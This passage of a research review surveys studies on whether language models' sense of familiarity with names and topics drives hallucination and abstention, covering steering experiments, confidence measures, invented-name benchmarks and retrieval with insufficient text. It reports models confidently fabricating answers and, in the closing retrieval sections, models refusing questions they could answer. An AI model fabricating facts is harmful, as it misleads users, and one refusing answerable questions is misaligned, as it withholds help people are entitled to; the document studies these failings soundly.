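If one unit out of four carries all the activity, the concentration is 1. If all four carry equal amounts, it is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25.

The AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for telling famous names from invented ones come from the best layer and the better of two such measures, and choosing the best result inflates any measure's score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the choice, the scores averaged about 0.65 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance, which is still far below the real scores.

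The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, at 0.97 to 1.00, so the main result can't be explained by invented names standing out as odd strings of letters. Obscure and invented athletes should be almost equally unfamiliar, so a pure familiarity signal would score near 0.5 when separating them. The actual scores were 0.70 to 0.82, which means the signal responds partly to something about the invented names themselves.

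A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish people and places into ten bands by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, he trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell popular names from invented ones, then checked whether its scores followed popularity among the real names. In the models with extensive Polish training, the rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57, where 1 would be an exact match. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, whose training was not mainly in Polish, it was at most 0.11.

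Developers made two of the Polish models by further training general ones, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. This supports the idea that the signal reflects how much a model has read about a subject, because the underlying model stayed the same while its exposure changed. But the extra text supplied facts as well as mentions, so the comparison doesn't separate familiarity from knowledge.

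The clearest steering result also comes from the follow-up and involves Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the models that refused questions without intervention. It declined 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of questions about obscure or invented ones. Brzezinka steered it along the direction from its average activity on unfamiliar names to its average activity on famous ones.

| Athletes in the question | Push | Refusals before | Refusals after |
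|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Towards unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | Towards familiar | 73% | 0% |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model made up fluent biographies. Random pushes of the same size never made it refuse, and they reduced its output to nonsense at the strength where the targeted push made it refuse requests about every famous athlete.

Brzezinka also extracted a refusal direction from a later layer by comparing unfamiliar names that the model refused with ones it answered. This direction was almost independent of the familiarity direction, so familiarity and refusal seem to be distinct in this model. That differs somewhat from what Itai and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

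One weakness is that he applied the push at every word, including those in the answer as the model wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can control refusals in Gemma-4-12B, but not that it normally does. The steering tests also covered only athletes, with 42 names in each group.

Recognition is not the only thing that affects whether this model refuses. In a wider test on all four subjects, it refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which looks more like a general tendency to refuse biographical questions than an effect of recognition. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models also had a familiarity signal, but each gave 1,600 answers without refusing once.

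### Right and wrong answers about familiar names

Even if a model did use its familiarity signal to determine when it answers, the signal would not help with errors about familiar subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that many such errors come from real associations with the subject. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may answer "Chicago" because his name often appears alongside that city's.

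To identify these errors, the team asked LLaMA-3-8B and a similar Mistral model 12,293 factual questions. They then blocked information from the subject's name from reaching later words and measured how far the predicted answer shifted. If the shift for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they called it an associated error, because the answer depended heavily on the name. They called the other wrong answers unassociated errors. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

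They then trained detectors to separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Internal activity at the last word of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

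Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. They conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored associations, and are a much weaker indicator of whether the result is true.

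Part of the contrast follows from how the team sorted the errors. Associated errors depend on the subject's name by definition, so they were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. The team also disrupted parts of the process that the sorting had not used, and found the same resemblance. The low detection scores are stronger evidence, because the definition doesn't prevent a detector from finding some other sign of error.

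Even for the most popular subjects, most of LLaMA's wrong answers were unassociated errors, which are easier to detect than associated ones. Of its answers about these subjects, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

These results are compatible with near-perfect familiarity signals, because separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones is different from separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about familiar names, half of them correctly, and 50 about unfamiliar names, all incorrectly. Suppose also that a signal indicates only whether a name is familiar, and is always correct. It scores each right answer higher than 50 of the 75 wrong answers and the same as the other 25. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC for right against wrong answers is (50 + 12.5) / 75, or about 0.83. Among the familiar names alone it is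 0.5. A researcher who pooled all 100 questions might think the signal detected errors, although it would be useless for detecting them when the model recognises the subject.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, but their questions mixed known and unknown subjects, so familiarity could account for some of the separation. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka avoided this problem by comparing only answers about famous athletes. His best result was 0.93, from a classifier trained on the largest model's activity. He treats this result as suggestive. It rests on 42 athletes, nine of whom the model got wrong, and the smaller models showed nothing as clear.

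Repeating the question works somewhat better. In the follow-up, Brzezinka sampled five answers to each question and measured how much their meaning varied, which is called semantic entropy. For real names, this predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 in the largest model of each family. The method requires generating five answers per question, and it can miss errors when a strong false association produces the same wrong answer every time. Cheang and colleagues report that other methods based on consistency are also poor at detecting associated errors.

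### Confidence after the answer

Most of the experiments on names used models with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer. Research on larger models has focused on the confidence they report in their answers.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model arrives at such a rating. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Steering the activity at the line break right after the answer changed the later rating, even though the text up to that point contained no request for one. Steering just before the answer had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The model apparently assesses its answer as soon as it produces it,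 and retrieves that assessment if prompted for a rating.

This assessment is distinct from the familiarity signal, which is present before any answer exists. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed a similar sequence for people, who first form a quick impression of the question and then make a judgement based on what they retrieve from memory. Nobody has yet shown that the early signal in a model contributes to the later assessment.

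The later assessment doesn't track truth especially well either. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The four main models included GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Ratings on a verbal scale separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, depending on the model and question set. The probability the model had assigned to its chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80.

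The ratings predicted the decision to show the answer better than they predicted whether it was right, by up to 0.26 in AUROC. To test whether this was simply because models base the decision on a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran statistically removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance on correctness. A similar gap between decisions and correctness appeared in four more models that reason before answering.

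In two Gemma models, activity just after the answer predicted whether the model would later show that answer or abstain, even though the option to abstain had not yet been mentioned. The directions for "will show the answer" and "is correct" were nearly at right angles, so activity could change along one without changing along the other. Steering Gemma 4 31B along a direction linked to its confidence ratings changed how often it chose to show its answer.

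The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so their decisions were somewhat related to correctness. But much of what made them commit to an answer was unrelated to whether it was true. Kumaran did not vary how well known the subjects were, so it remains to be tested whether recognising a subject makes these larger models more likely to commit to an answer.

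## Questions about invented names and little-known facts

Tests that only ask a model questions cover many more models than tests that steer its internals, because anyone can ask questions and few researchers can steer. The simplest ask about something the researchers made up. The model answers without looking anything up, and no definite answer can be right because the subject doesn't exist. Researchers therefore need no answer key and don't have to work out whether the model stored a fact but failed to recall it. They only have to judge whether a reply gives a specific detail, such as a date or a place, or admits ignorance.

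### Invented terms and names

For *PhantomBench*, Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen invented about 62,000 technical terms and names. They made terms by splicing parts of real words together and putting the result into a real phrase. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made names by joining a common pattern to a rarer word from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and removed anything that appeared in it. A few of the remaining terms may still be real, since the collection stops in 2023 and no collection is complete.

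Some questions asked whether the named thing existed. Others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. A separate model classified each reply as an abstention or not. The table gives, for five of the 21 models, the percentage of replies about invented names that were not abstentions.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
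| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

GPT-OSS-20B rarely said that invented things existed when asked directly, but when asked where they were, it gave a location for 80% of them. Much of the failure therefore comes from the wording of the question. The model has some ability to tell that a thing is not real, but doesn't use it when the question assumes the thing exists.

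Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the error rate on "where" questions about names fell to 16% at 14 billion parameters and then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Specialised training gave mixed results. One medical model made about half as many errors on invented medical terms as its general counterpart (47% against 90%), but another medical model and a legal one made more errors than their general counterparts. These two worse results are weak evidence that familiarity with a field makes a model more likely to answer, because further training can also change how readily a model answers questions of any kind.

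A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented concepts, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real ones. The models that did best on invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about common real concepts, which suggests that part of their success came from a general tendency to decline. The researchers also read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 contained a false claim about a related subject.

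They also compared invented concepts with real ones that were rare (at most 15 appearances in the text collection) or common (at least 500). Across eight models and several kinds of question, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare concepts and at 0.322 with the rate on common ones. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which is useful because answers about rare subjects are hard to check. Part of the difference between the correlations may arise because models seldom decline questions about common concepts, so those abstention rates have less room to vary.

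### Answers that come from the question

Models make up answers to some kinds of question much more often than to others, even when the subjects are equally unknown. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SyntHal to study why. They wrote questions about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, such as that between a star and its constellation or a company and its chief executive. They hypothesized that models answer more often when the relation is more regular, meaning that one simple rule leads from any subject to roughly the right answer.

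To measure this, they used real facts. Let s be the list of numbers that represents a subject inside the model, and o the list that represents the correct answer. On three-quarters of the facts for a relation, they fitted a single rule,

ô = Ws + b,

where W is a table of weights that transforms the subject's numbers and b is a fixed offset. On the remaining facts, they measured how much closer the rule's prediction ô was to the answer than the subject had been:

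regularity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)].

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Suppose these lists had only two numbers, with a real star at (1, 0) and its constellation at (0, 1). Suppose also that the fitted rule multiplies the star's numbers by 0.75 and then adds (0, 1). The star and constellation are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. The rule predicts (0.75, 1), which has a similarity of 0.8 to the constellation, so this fact contributes 0.8 to the average.

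For an invented star at (−1, 0), directly opposite the real one, the same rule predicts (−0.75, 1), whose similarity to the constellation is again 0.8. The result looks like a constellation because of the offset, which is the same for every star, so its plausibility comes entirely from the question and not from the name.

Constellations scored 0.92 for regularity and chief executives 0.62. Across the 15 relations, all four main models invented answers more often when the relation was more regular, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. When asked which constellation the invented star Bolo-03459 belongs to, one model replied "Scorpius". Models did not always refuse to answer when the relation was irregular, though. For example, a model named a nonexistent person, Golan Vekstein, as chief executive of the invented company Dalete Systems.

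This evidence is only correlational and rests on 15 relations. Lu and colleagues did not alter a relation's regularity or show that the models use such a rule when they answer. Guessing may instead be easier because regular relations have fewer likely answers (there are only 88 constellations, for example). Statistical controls suggest that regularity matters beyond this, but they can't fully separate the two. Under either explanation, a model can produce a confident, well-formed answer without recognising anything about the subject.

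### Real subjects and missing facts

Invented names mostly test how a model responds to subjects that are unfamiliar to it and about which it has no information. A model could pass such a test and still fail when the subject is familiar but it lacks the fact requested. In Brzezinka's Polish models, for instance, the familiarity signal indicated when a subject was unfamiliar, but not when the model lacked a fact about a familiar subject.

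The two cases can overlap, because an invented name can contain familiar parts. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) lists "iPhone 19 Pro" and "U-Bahn Dresden" among 100 things that don't exist. The models in *When the Text Is Silent* reliably took slightly altered names of public figures to mean the real people. An answer about an invented subject may therefore come from recognising something similar.

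Questions about obscure details of real subjects come closer to the familiar-unknown case. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 such questions generated from good-quality Wikipedia pages, including one about who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of the questions and was wrong on 45% of those it answered. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and was wrong on 27% of the rest. The pages came from ten bands of prominence, so many of the subjects were not famous. The models had probably trained on Wikipedia, so some of the errors may be failures to recall a stored fact.

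Researchers can also attach a false premise to a familiar subject. An example is "Why did Jane Austen set *Emma* in Scotland?", since the novel is set in England. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) uses this approach with well-known politicians. The approach ensures that the subject is familiar, but a model that goes along with the premise may only be deferring to the user. The PhantomBench results show that presuppositions have a large effect even when the subject doesn't exist. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to attach similar premises to obscure subjects and compare the results.

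### Popularity, accuracy and confidence

If familiarity misleads models, their confidence should rise faster than their accuracy as subjects become better known. Accuracy does rise. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, the same kind of question that produced the false attribution to Karpathy. The error rate was the share of wrong or missing names among all the names in the true and generated lists. It was above 98% in every model for papers with at most two citations, but for the most cited papers it was 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

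Familiarity is therefore a good guide on average, as it is for people. But the instructions required a list of names, with no option to decline, so this experiment can't show whether a model is more likely to answer when a paper is well known.

GPT-4o's results are another case of a model recognizing more than it can recall. It could hardly ever name who wrote the least cited papers, but it picked the right answer from four options with 79% accuracy after correction for guessing. It may have done this partly by matching names to topics. When Zhong and colleagues made the wrong options harder to rule out by substituting a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy dropped but stayed far above chance.

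A subject's fame also affects the kinds of errors a model makes. Some errors are driven by a real association with the subject, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, and detectors tend to miss them. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, these made up about one in a hundred of LLaMA-3-8B's errors on the least popular subjects and nearly three in ten on the most popular, although the model made fewer errors on popular subjects.

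*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence directly, unlike these two comparisons. It recorded the probability that six models assigned to their own answers to questions about films, songs and basketball players. It measured a subject's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. The models' confidence averaged 0.765 even when their answers were wrong.

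The popularity of the subject in the question had little to do with confidence in wrong answers. For films, the correlation was only about 0.05 once the researchers had controlled for other kinds of popularity. Confidence correlated more strongly with how often the wrong answer and the subject appeared together in Wikipedia articles, at 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. Basketball was an exception. The questions asked where a player was born, few players shared an article with any city, and the player's own popularity had a modest correlation with confidence of about 0.16.

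This doesn't fit a simple cue-familiarity account, in which a well-known name in the question is enough to raise confidence. It is closer to Koriat's accessibility account, in which confidence depends on what comes to mind. But Ni and colleagues did not manipulate popularity, and they studied confidence in answers the models had already given, not the decision to answer.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each multiple-choice question and its correct answer the same but changed how well known the wrong options were, judging by Wikipedia page views. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one set of questions.

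| Model | Random wrong options | All better known than the right answer | All less known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45 | 46 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 55 | 65 |

Better-known wrong options lowered the two large models' scores by 6 or 7 percentage points but didn't lower the two small models' scores. Abdallah and colleagues report a much larger drop for their 22 open models. As the chosen option became more popular, accuracy fell from 45% to 3%, while confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. But the test's design caused part of this drop. Most versions made the wrong options more popular than the right one, so a model that chose a very popular option was nearly always wrong.

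In another version, the correct answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. The models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time, the popular name 34% of the time, and the obscure names the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. Popularity made some difference, but the models' main failing was rarely rejecting all the names.

On this evidence, models answer questions about well-known subjects much better, and popularity does not generally raise their confidence faster than their accuracy. Their confidence in wrong answers depends more on what they associate with the subject than on how well known it is.

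### Errors on facts the model has

A model that makes a confident error about a famous subject may still know the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models each trivia question six times and counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right. They then asked the same questions again with different introductions. Some asked for accurate answers, some imitated ordinary users, and one described a weak student who only needed to pass a test.

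The models answered incorrectly on 3–14% of the facts they knew. Even the harmless introductions caused such errors. Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox".

Simhi and colleagues checked that the models had the knowledge by steering them towards the internal activity that accompanied correct answers. Steering can't add a missing fact. It corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts but only 5–7% of errors on facts the models had never produced in six attempts. This difference supports the researchers' sorting of errors by whether the model knew the fact, although most errors of both kinds remained.

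They also measured how certain the models were, for instance by the probability of an answer's first word, and set a cut-off for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were above this cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure, although the models had repeatedly given the right answers before.

Researchers who collected confident errors about familiar subjects would therefore mix facts the model lacks with facts it failed to produce on that occasion. The sorting in HACK could help reduce this problem. Researchers could ask for each fact several times, keep only the facts the model never gets right, and then compare how often it declines questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

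## Retrieved text that is on the topic but lacks the answer

With retrieval, a model can read a fact instead of recalling it, which helps because the model's memory is limited and goes out of date. But the search returns the documents that best match the question even if none of them contains the answer, so the model can receive text about the right subject that lacks the fact.

Retrieved text that is on the topic but lacks the answer could work like the priming that makes people feel they know an answer, because it makes the subject more familiar without supplying the fact. Unlike priming, it may also contain information that narrows down the answer, so a model that answers after reading it may be making a sensible guess.

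### Relevance and sufficiency

A model can learn to abstain because a passage is off topic rather than because it lacks the answer. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained the model T5-XL to answer questions paired with passages that contained the answer, and to output "unanswerable" for questions paired with random passages. It then abstained on 98% of new questions with random passages. They also had ChatGPT write passages that discussed each question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the passage praised the performance but left out the actor's name. The model abstained on only 1.1% of questions paired with these passages.

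The model had probably learned only to check whether the passage and the question were about the same topic. When the team added training questions that people had written to be unanswerable from a related text, abstention on the same test rose to 99.9%. In this model, at least, the failure came from the training examples and was easy to fix.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. This definition does not depend on topic. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A passage can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is false.

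They found that models abstained less often once they had retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in one set, and with insufficient text the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. They also answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, so insufficient text is not always a reason to abstain. Sometimes the answer was already in the model's memory, sometimes the question had only two possible answers, and sometimes the text supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest.

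### Passages that give only a broader name

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied one common kind of insufficient text, which gives the answer too broadly. They took facts about drugs and diseases from a medical database called PrimeKG, and text about each drug from Wikipedia and research abstracts. They sorted the text into three kinds:

- a named page contains the exact disease;
- a family-only page contains a broader category that the disease belongs to, but not the disease;
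- a silent page describes the drug and contains neither.

The database lists lovastatin as a treatment for a particular inherited form of hyperlipidemia, an excess of fats in the blood. The page about the drug mentions hyperlipidemia but doesn't name the form. Without the page, OLMo 2 7B chose the right form with a probability of 0.95, but it switched to a different form when given the page. Qwen2.5 7B abstained without the page and chose correctly with it.

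Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The main analysis covers the 481 questions whose four wrong diseases were all closely related to the right answer. Precision is the share of a model's answers that were right, excluding abstentions.

| Model | Abstained, silent page | Abstained, family-only page | Precision, named page | Precision, family-only page |
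|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 95.0% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 90.6% | 53.3% |

These columns compare different facts, and some facts may invite more guessing whatever the page contains. Even with no page, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on only 32% of the family-only questions but 59% of the silent ones. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared each question with itself. Let y be 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. The page effect for a question is

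page effect = y(with the page) − y(without the page),

which is 1 if the page turns an answer into an abstention and −1 if it does the reverse. Their main measure is

Δ = average page effect on family-only questions − average page effect on silent questions.

Averaged over the three models, a silent page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, and a family-only page raised it by 14.7, so Δ was −13.8 (95% confidence interval −20.3 to −7.5). The models therefore answered more often with a family-only page than with a silent one, but less often than with no page. Of the 13.8 points of extra answers, 7.7 were wrong and 6.1 were right.

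Δ varied widely across the models in the average. It was −22.1 for OLMo and −18.2 for Granite, but only −1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Editing the page

To hold the fact constant, Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions with named pages and made two edited versions of each page. In one they replaced every mention of the disease with the name of its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contains the answer, and the question, options and model stayed the same. Models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the page included the family name. This time all three models showed the effect, including Qwen2.5 7B, which abstained 70.0% of the time with the sentences deleted and 43.8% with the family name.

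The effect was larger in a second subject, ecology, with questions such as which plant a butterfly feeds on. On 255 such questions, replacing the species with its genus lowered abstention by 27.7 points compared with deleting the sentence.

This is good evidence of cause because the researchers changed the page themselves, so differences in how famous the drug is or how hard the fact is can't explain the result. It is less clear which words matter, because deleting the sentence removes both the family name and the statement that the drug treats something. A third version, stating only that lovastatin treats "a certain condition", would separate the two.

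### Whether the extra guesses are reasonable

A defender of the models could reply that partial evidence should make the models answer more often. If the page narrows the answer to one family, a guess within that family is more likely to be correct, and a model that abstains gives up that chance.

The edit test partly supports this reply. Of the 17.4 points of extra answers, 12.3 were right and 5.1 were wrong. But these questions favoured guessing. The models already knew more of the facts that had named pages, answering 51–65% of the matched questions correctly without a page. Also, only 106 questions with named pages had close relatives for all four wrong options, so at least 24 of the 130 included a more distant disease, which the family name could help rule out.

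Pages that were family-only to begin with are a fairer test, and the models' guesses were much worse on them. Between 45% and 59% of their answers were right, only a little better than the 39–52% of answers that were right on the same questions with no page. On the species questions, 22–28% of their answers were right, compared with 20% for picking one of the five species at random.

One of those questions asks which plant species the American painted lady butterfly feeds on. The page mentions the genus *Antennaria*, but every option is an *Antennaria* species, so that doesn't eliminate any of them. OLMo and Granite both abstained without the page, but each chose a wrong species when given it.

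Whether a guess is worth making also depends on what an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) points on average, so it pays only if

c < p / (1 − p).

At the precision seen on the drug questions, guessing is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.8 to 1.5 times what a right answer gains. For the species questions, the limit is 0.3 to 0.4 times. Guessing would make sense in most quizzes, but naming the wrong disease to someone asking about a medicine would probably harm them more than naming the right one would help.

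The reply also doesn't explain the models' confidence. They should have been unsure if they were weighing partial evidence well, but on family-only pages a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.99 and its right ones 0.98.

Precision may be somewhat understated because the database is incomplete. For moxifloxacin, some models chose Legionnaires' disease, which the drug does treat but the database does not list. The multiple-choice format also affects the results. In a smaller test without options, no model gave the exact disease after reading a family-only page, and 17.5–45% of the replies gave the family instead, which a reader might find useful but which doesn't answer the question.

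### Remedies that failed, and a lookup that partly worked

Rayeed and colleagues tried three simple remedies.

The first was to accept only confident answers. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.87 on named pages, but only 0.59 to 0.72 on family-only pages. A cut-off that kept most of the right answers would also keep many wrong ones.

The larger model was not more precise on family-only pages either, with 58.4% for Qwen2.5 14B and 59.4% for the 7B version. However, family-only and silent pages did not have reliably different effects on either model's abstentions, so it is unclear whether the family name still influenced the larger model or these facts were just hard for it.

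They also told the models to abstain if the page gave only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on family-only pages, but also by 9.1 points on named pages, which contained the answer. Precision on family-only pages stayed between 48% and 65%. OLMo abstained more often on every kind of page, and Granite hardly changed.

Looking up the disease family in an ontology was more promising. An ontology is a structured catalogue of categories and their members, so a family name can lead to a list of specific diseases. For 410 facts where the text gave only the family, the list for the correct family contained the answer 98.5% of the time and typically had 14 entries.

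The correct family was hard to find on the page because an article about a drug also mentions side effects, warnings and other uses. Automatic name matching produced a usable list containing the answer for only 19.8% of the facts. Letting Qwen2.5 7B choose the family raised this to 30.0%, and the share of facts the whole process got right rose from 10.0% to 26.8%.

The model was still guessing at the last step, choosing one disease from the list. Even with the correct family, it chose a disease that the drug treats, or must not be given for, only 35.9% of the time. Always picking the disease with the most research abstracts, regardless of the drug, was more accurate, at 46.8%.

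### Missing, misleading and partial answers

A passage can also contain a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the missing condition, all five passages ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. In the misleading condition, one passage contained a false answer. For a question about who sang a song, for example, he replaced the singer's name, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer in an otherwise accurate passage.

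When told to abstain if the passages were not enough, the models answered at most 1% of questions in the missing condition and 41.6% in the misleading condition. Of the answers in the misleading condition, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were right.

On-topic text alone was therefore not enough to make these models answer. This is consistent with the result for the pages about drugs, which lacked the answer and made models more cautious. In both studies, the passages that made models less likely to abstain contained something that could pass for an answer, either a broader name or a false one.

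The misleading passages, however, have a different fault from familiarity without knowledge. They meet Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so a model that only checks whether the text answers the question will accept them. It needs another source to compare them with. Setiawan tried using the model's own memory, and had the model abstain whenever its confident answer without the passages disagreed with the answer it gave with them. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models also abstained on half of the questions they had answered correctly with good passages. Memory was a poor check because the models could answer only 12% of the questions without passages.

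Retrieved text may also cover only part of a question. A student might ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course needs, and whether a 70% average is enough, when the assistant's material covers only the first two. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a pilot that tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 such cases and scored each part of the question separately. Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and point out gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

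That large drop suggests that the models could identify which parts the material covered. By default, they seem to have used the material to supplement their own knowledge, which was reasonable, since the prompt did not restrict them to it. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, because Mohammadi counted any claim that went beyond the material as unsupported.

The remaining errors were subtler. The models often made the material sound more definite than it was, for instance by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score is 6.5. Estimates of how often they added unsupported claims to covered parts depend heavily on which model does the scoring. With the instruction in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 found such claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers, respectively.

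### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small models. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested more broadly whether models abstain when the retrieved text lacks the answer, using 27 models and questions about the game Minecraft. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, and 300 of the questions were about features the wiki documented only later. One question asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

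A reply counted as a correct abstention only if the model stated that it lacked the information. Qwen3 32B's reply that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and gave no protection counted as a failure. The table shows correct abstentions on the 300 questions. The average covers 40 set-ups because the researchers tested some models both with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
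|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% |
| Average of all set-ups | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

Thakur and colleagues found that one search made models much better at abstaining, which seems to contradict Joren and colleagues' result. But Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including those the retrieved text answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only on questions the text didn't answer. The studies also used different models and prompts.

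Further searches undid part of the gain and only raised accuracy on answerable questions from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search when asked about a new creature called a Sulfur Cube. It then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes, an older creature, and answered from that. This looks like familiarity substituting for knowledge, but it is only one example. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention, so the drop in abstention may simply come from the amount of text. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining.

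On-topic text can also make models too cautious. In *MuninAI* (2026), two Qwen models scored lower with retrieved research abstracts than with none, because when the abstracts lacked a value, the models took that as a reason not to answer from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were overconfident when passages lacked the answer, but also tended to refuse questions they could have answered. The balance between these faults varies by model. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining when the evidence was insufficient, but it also abstained on 26% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

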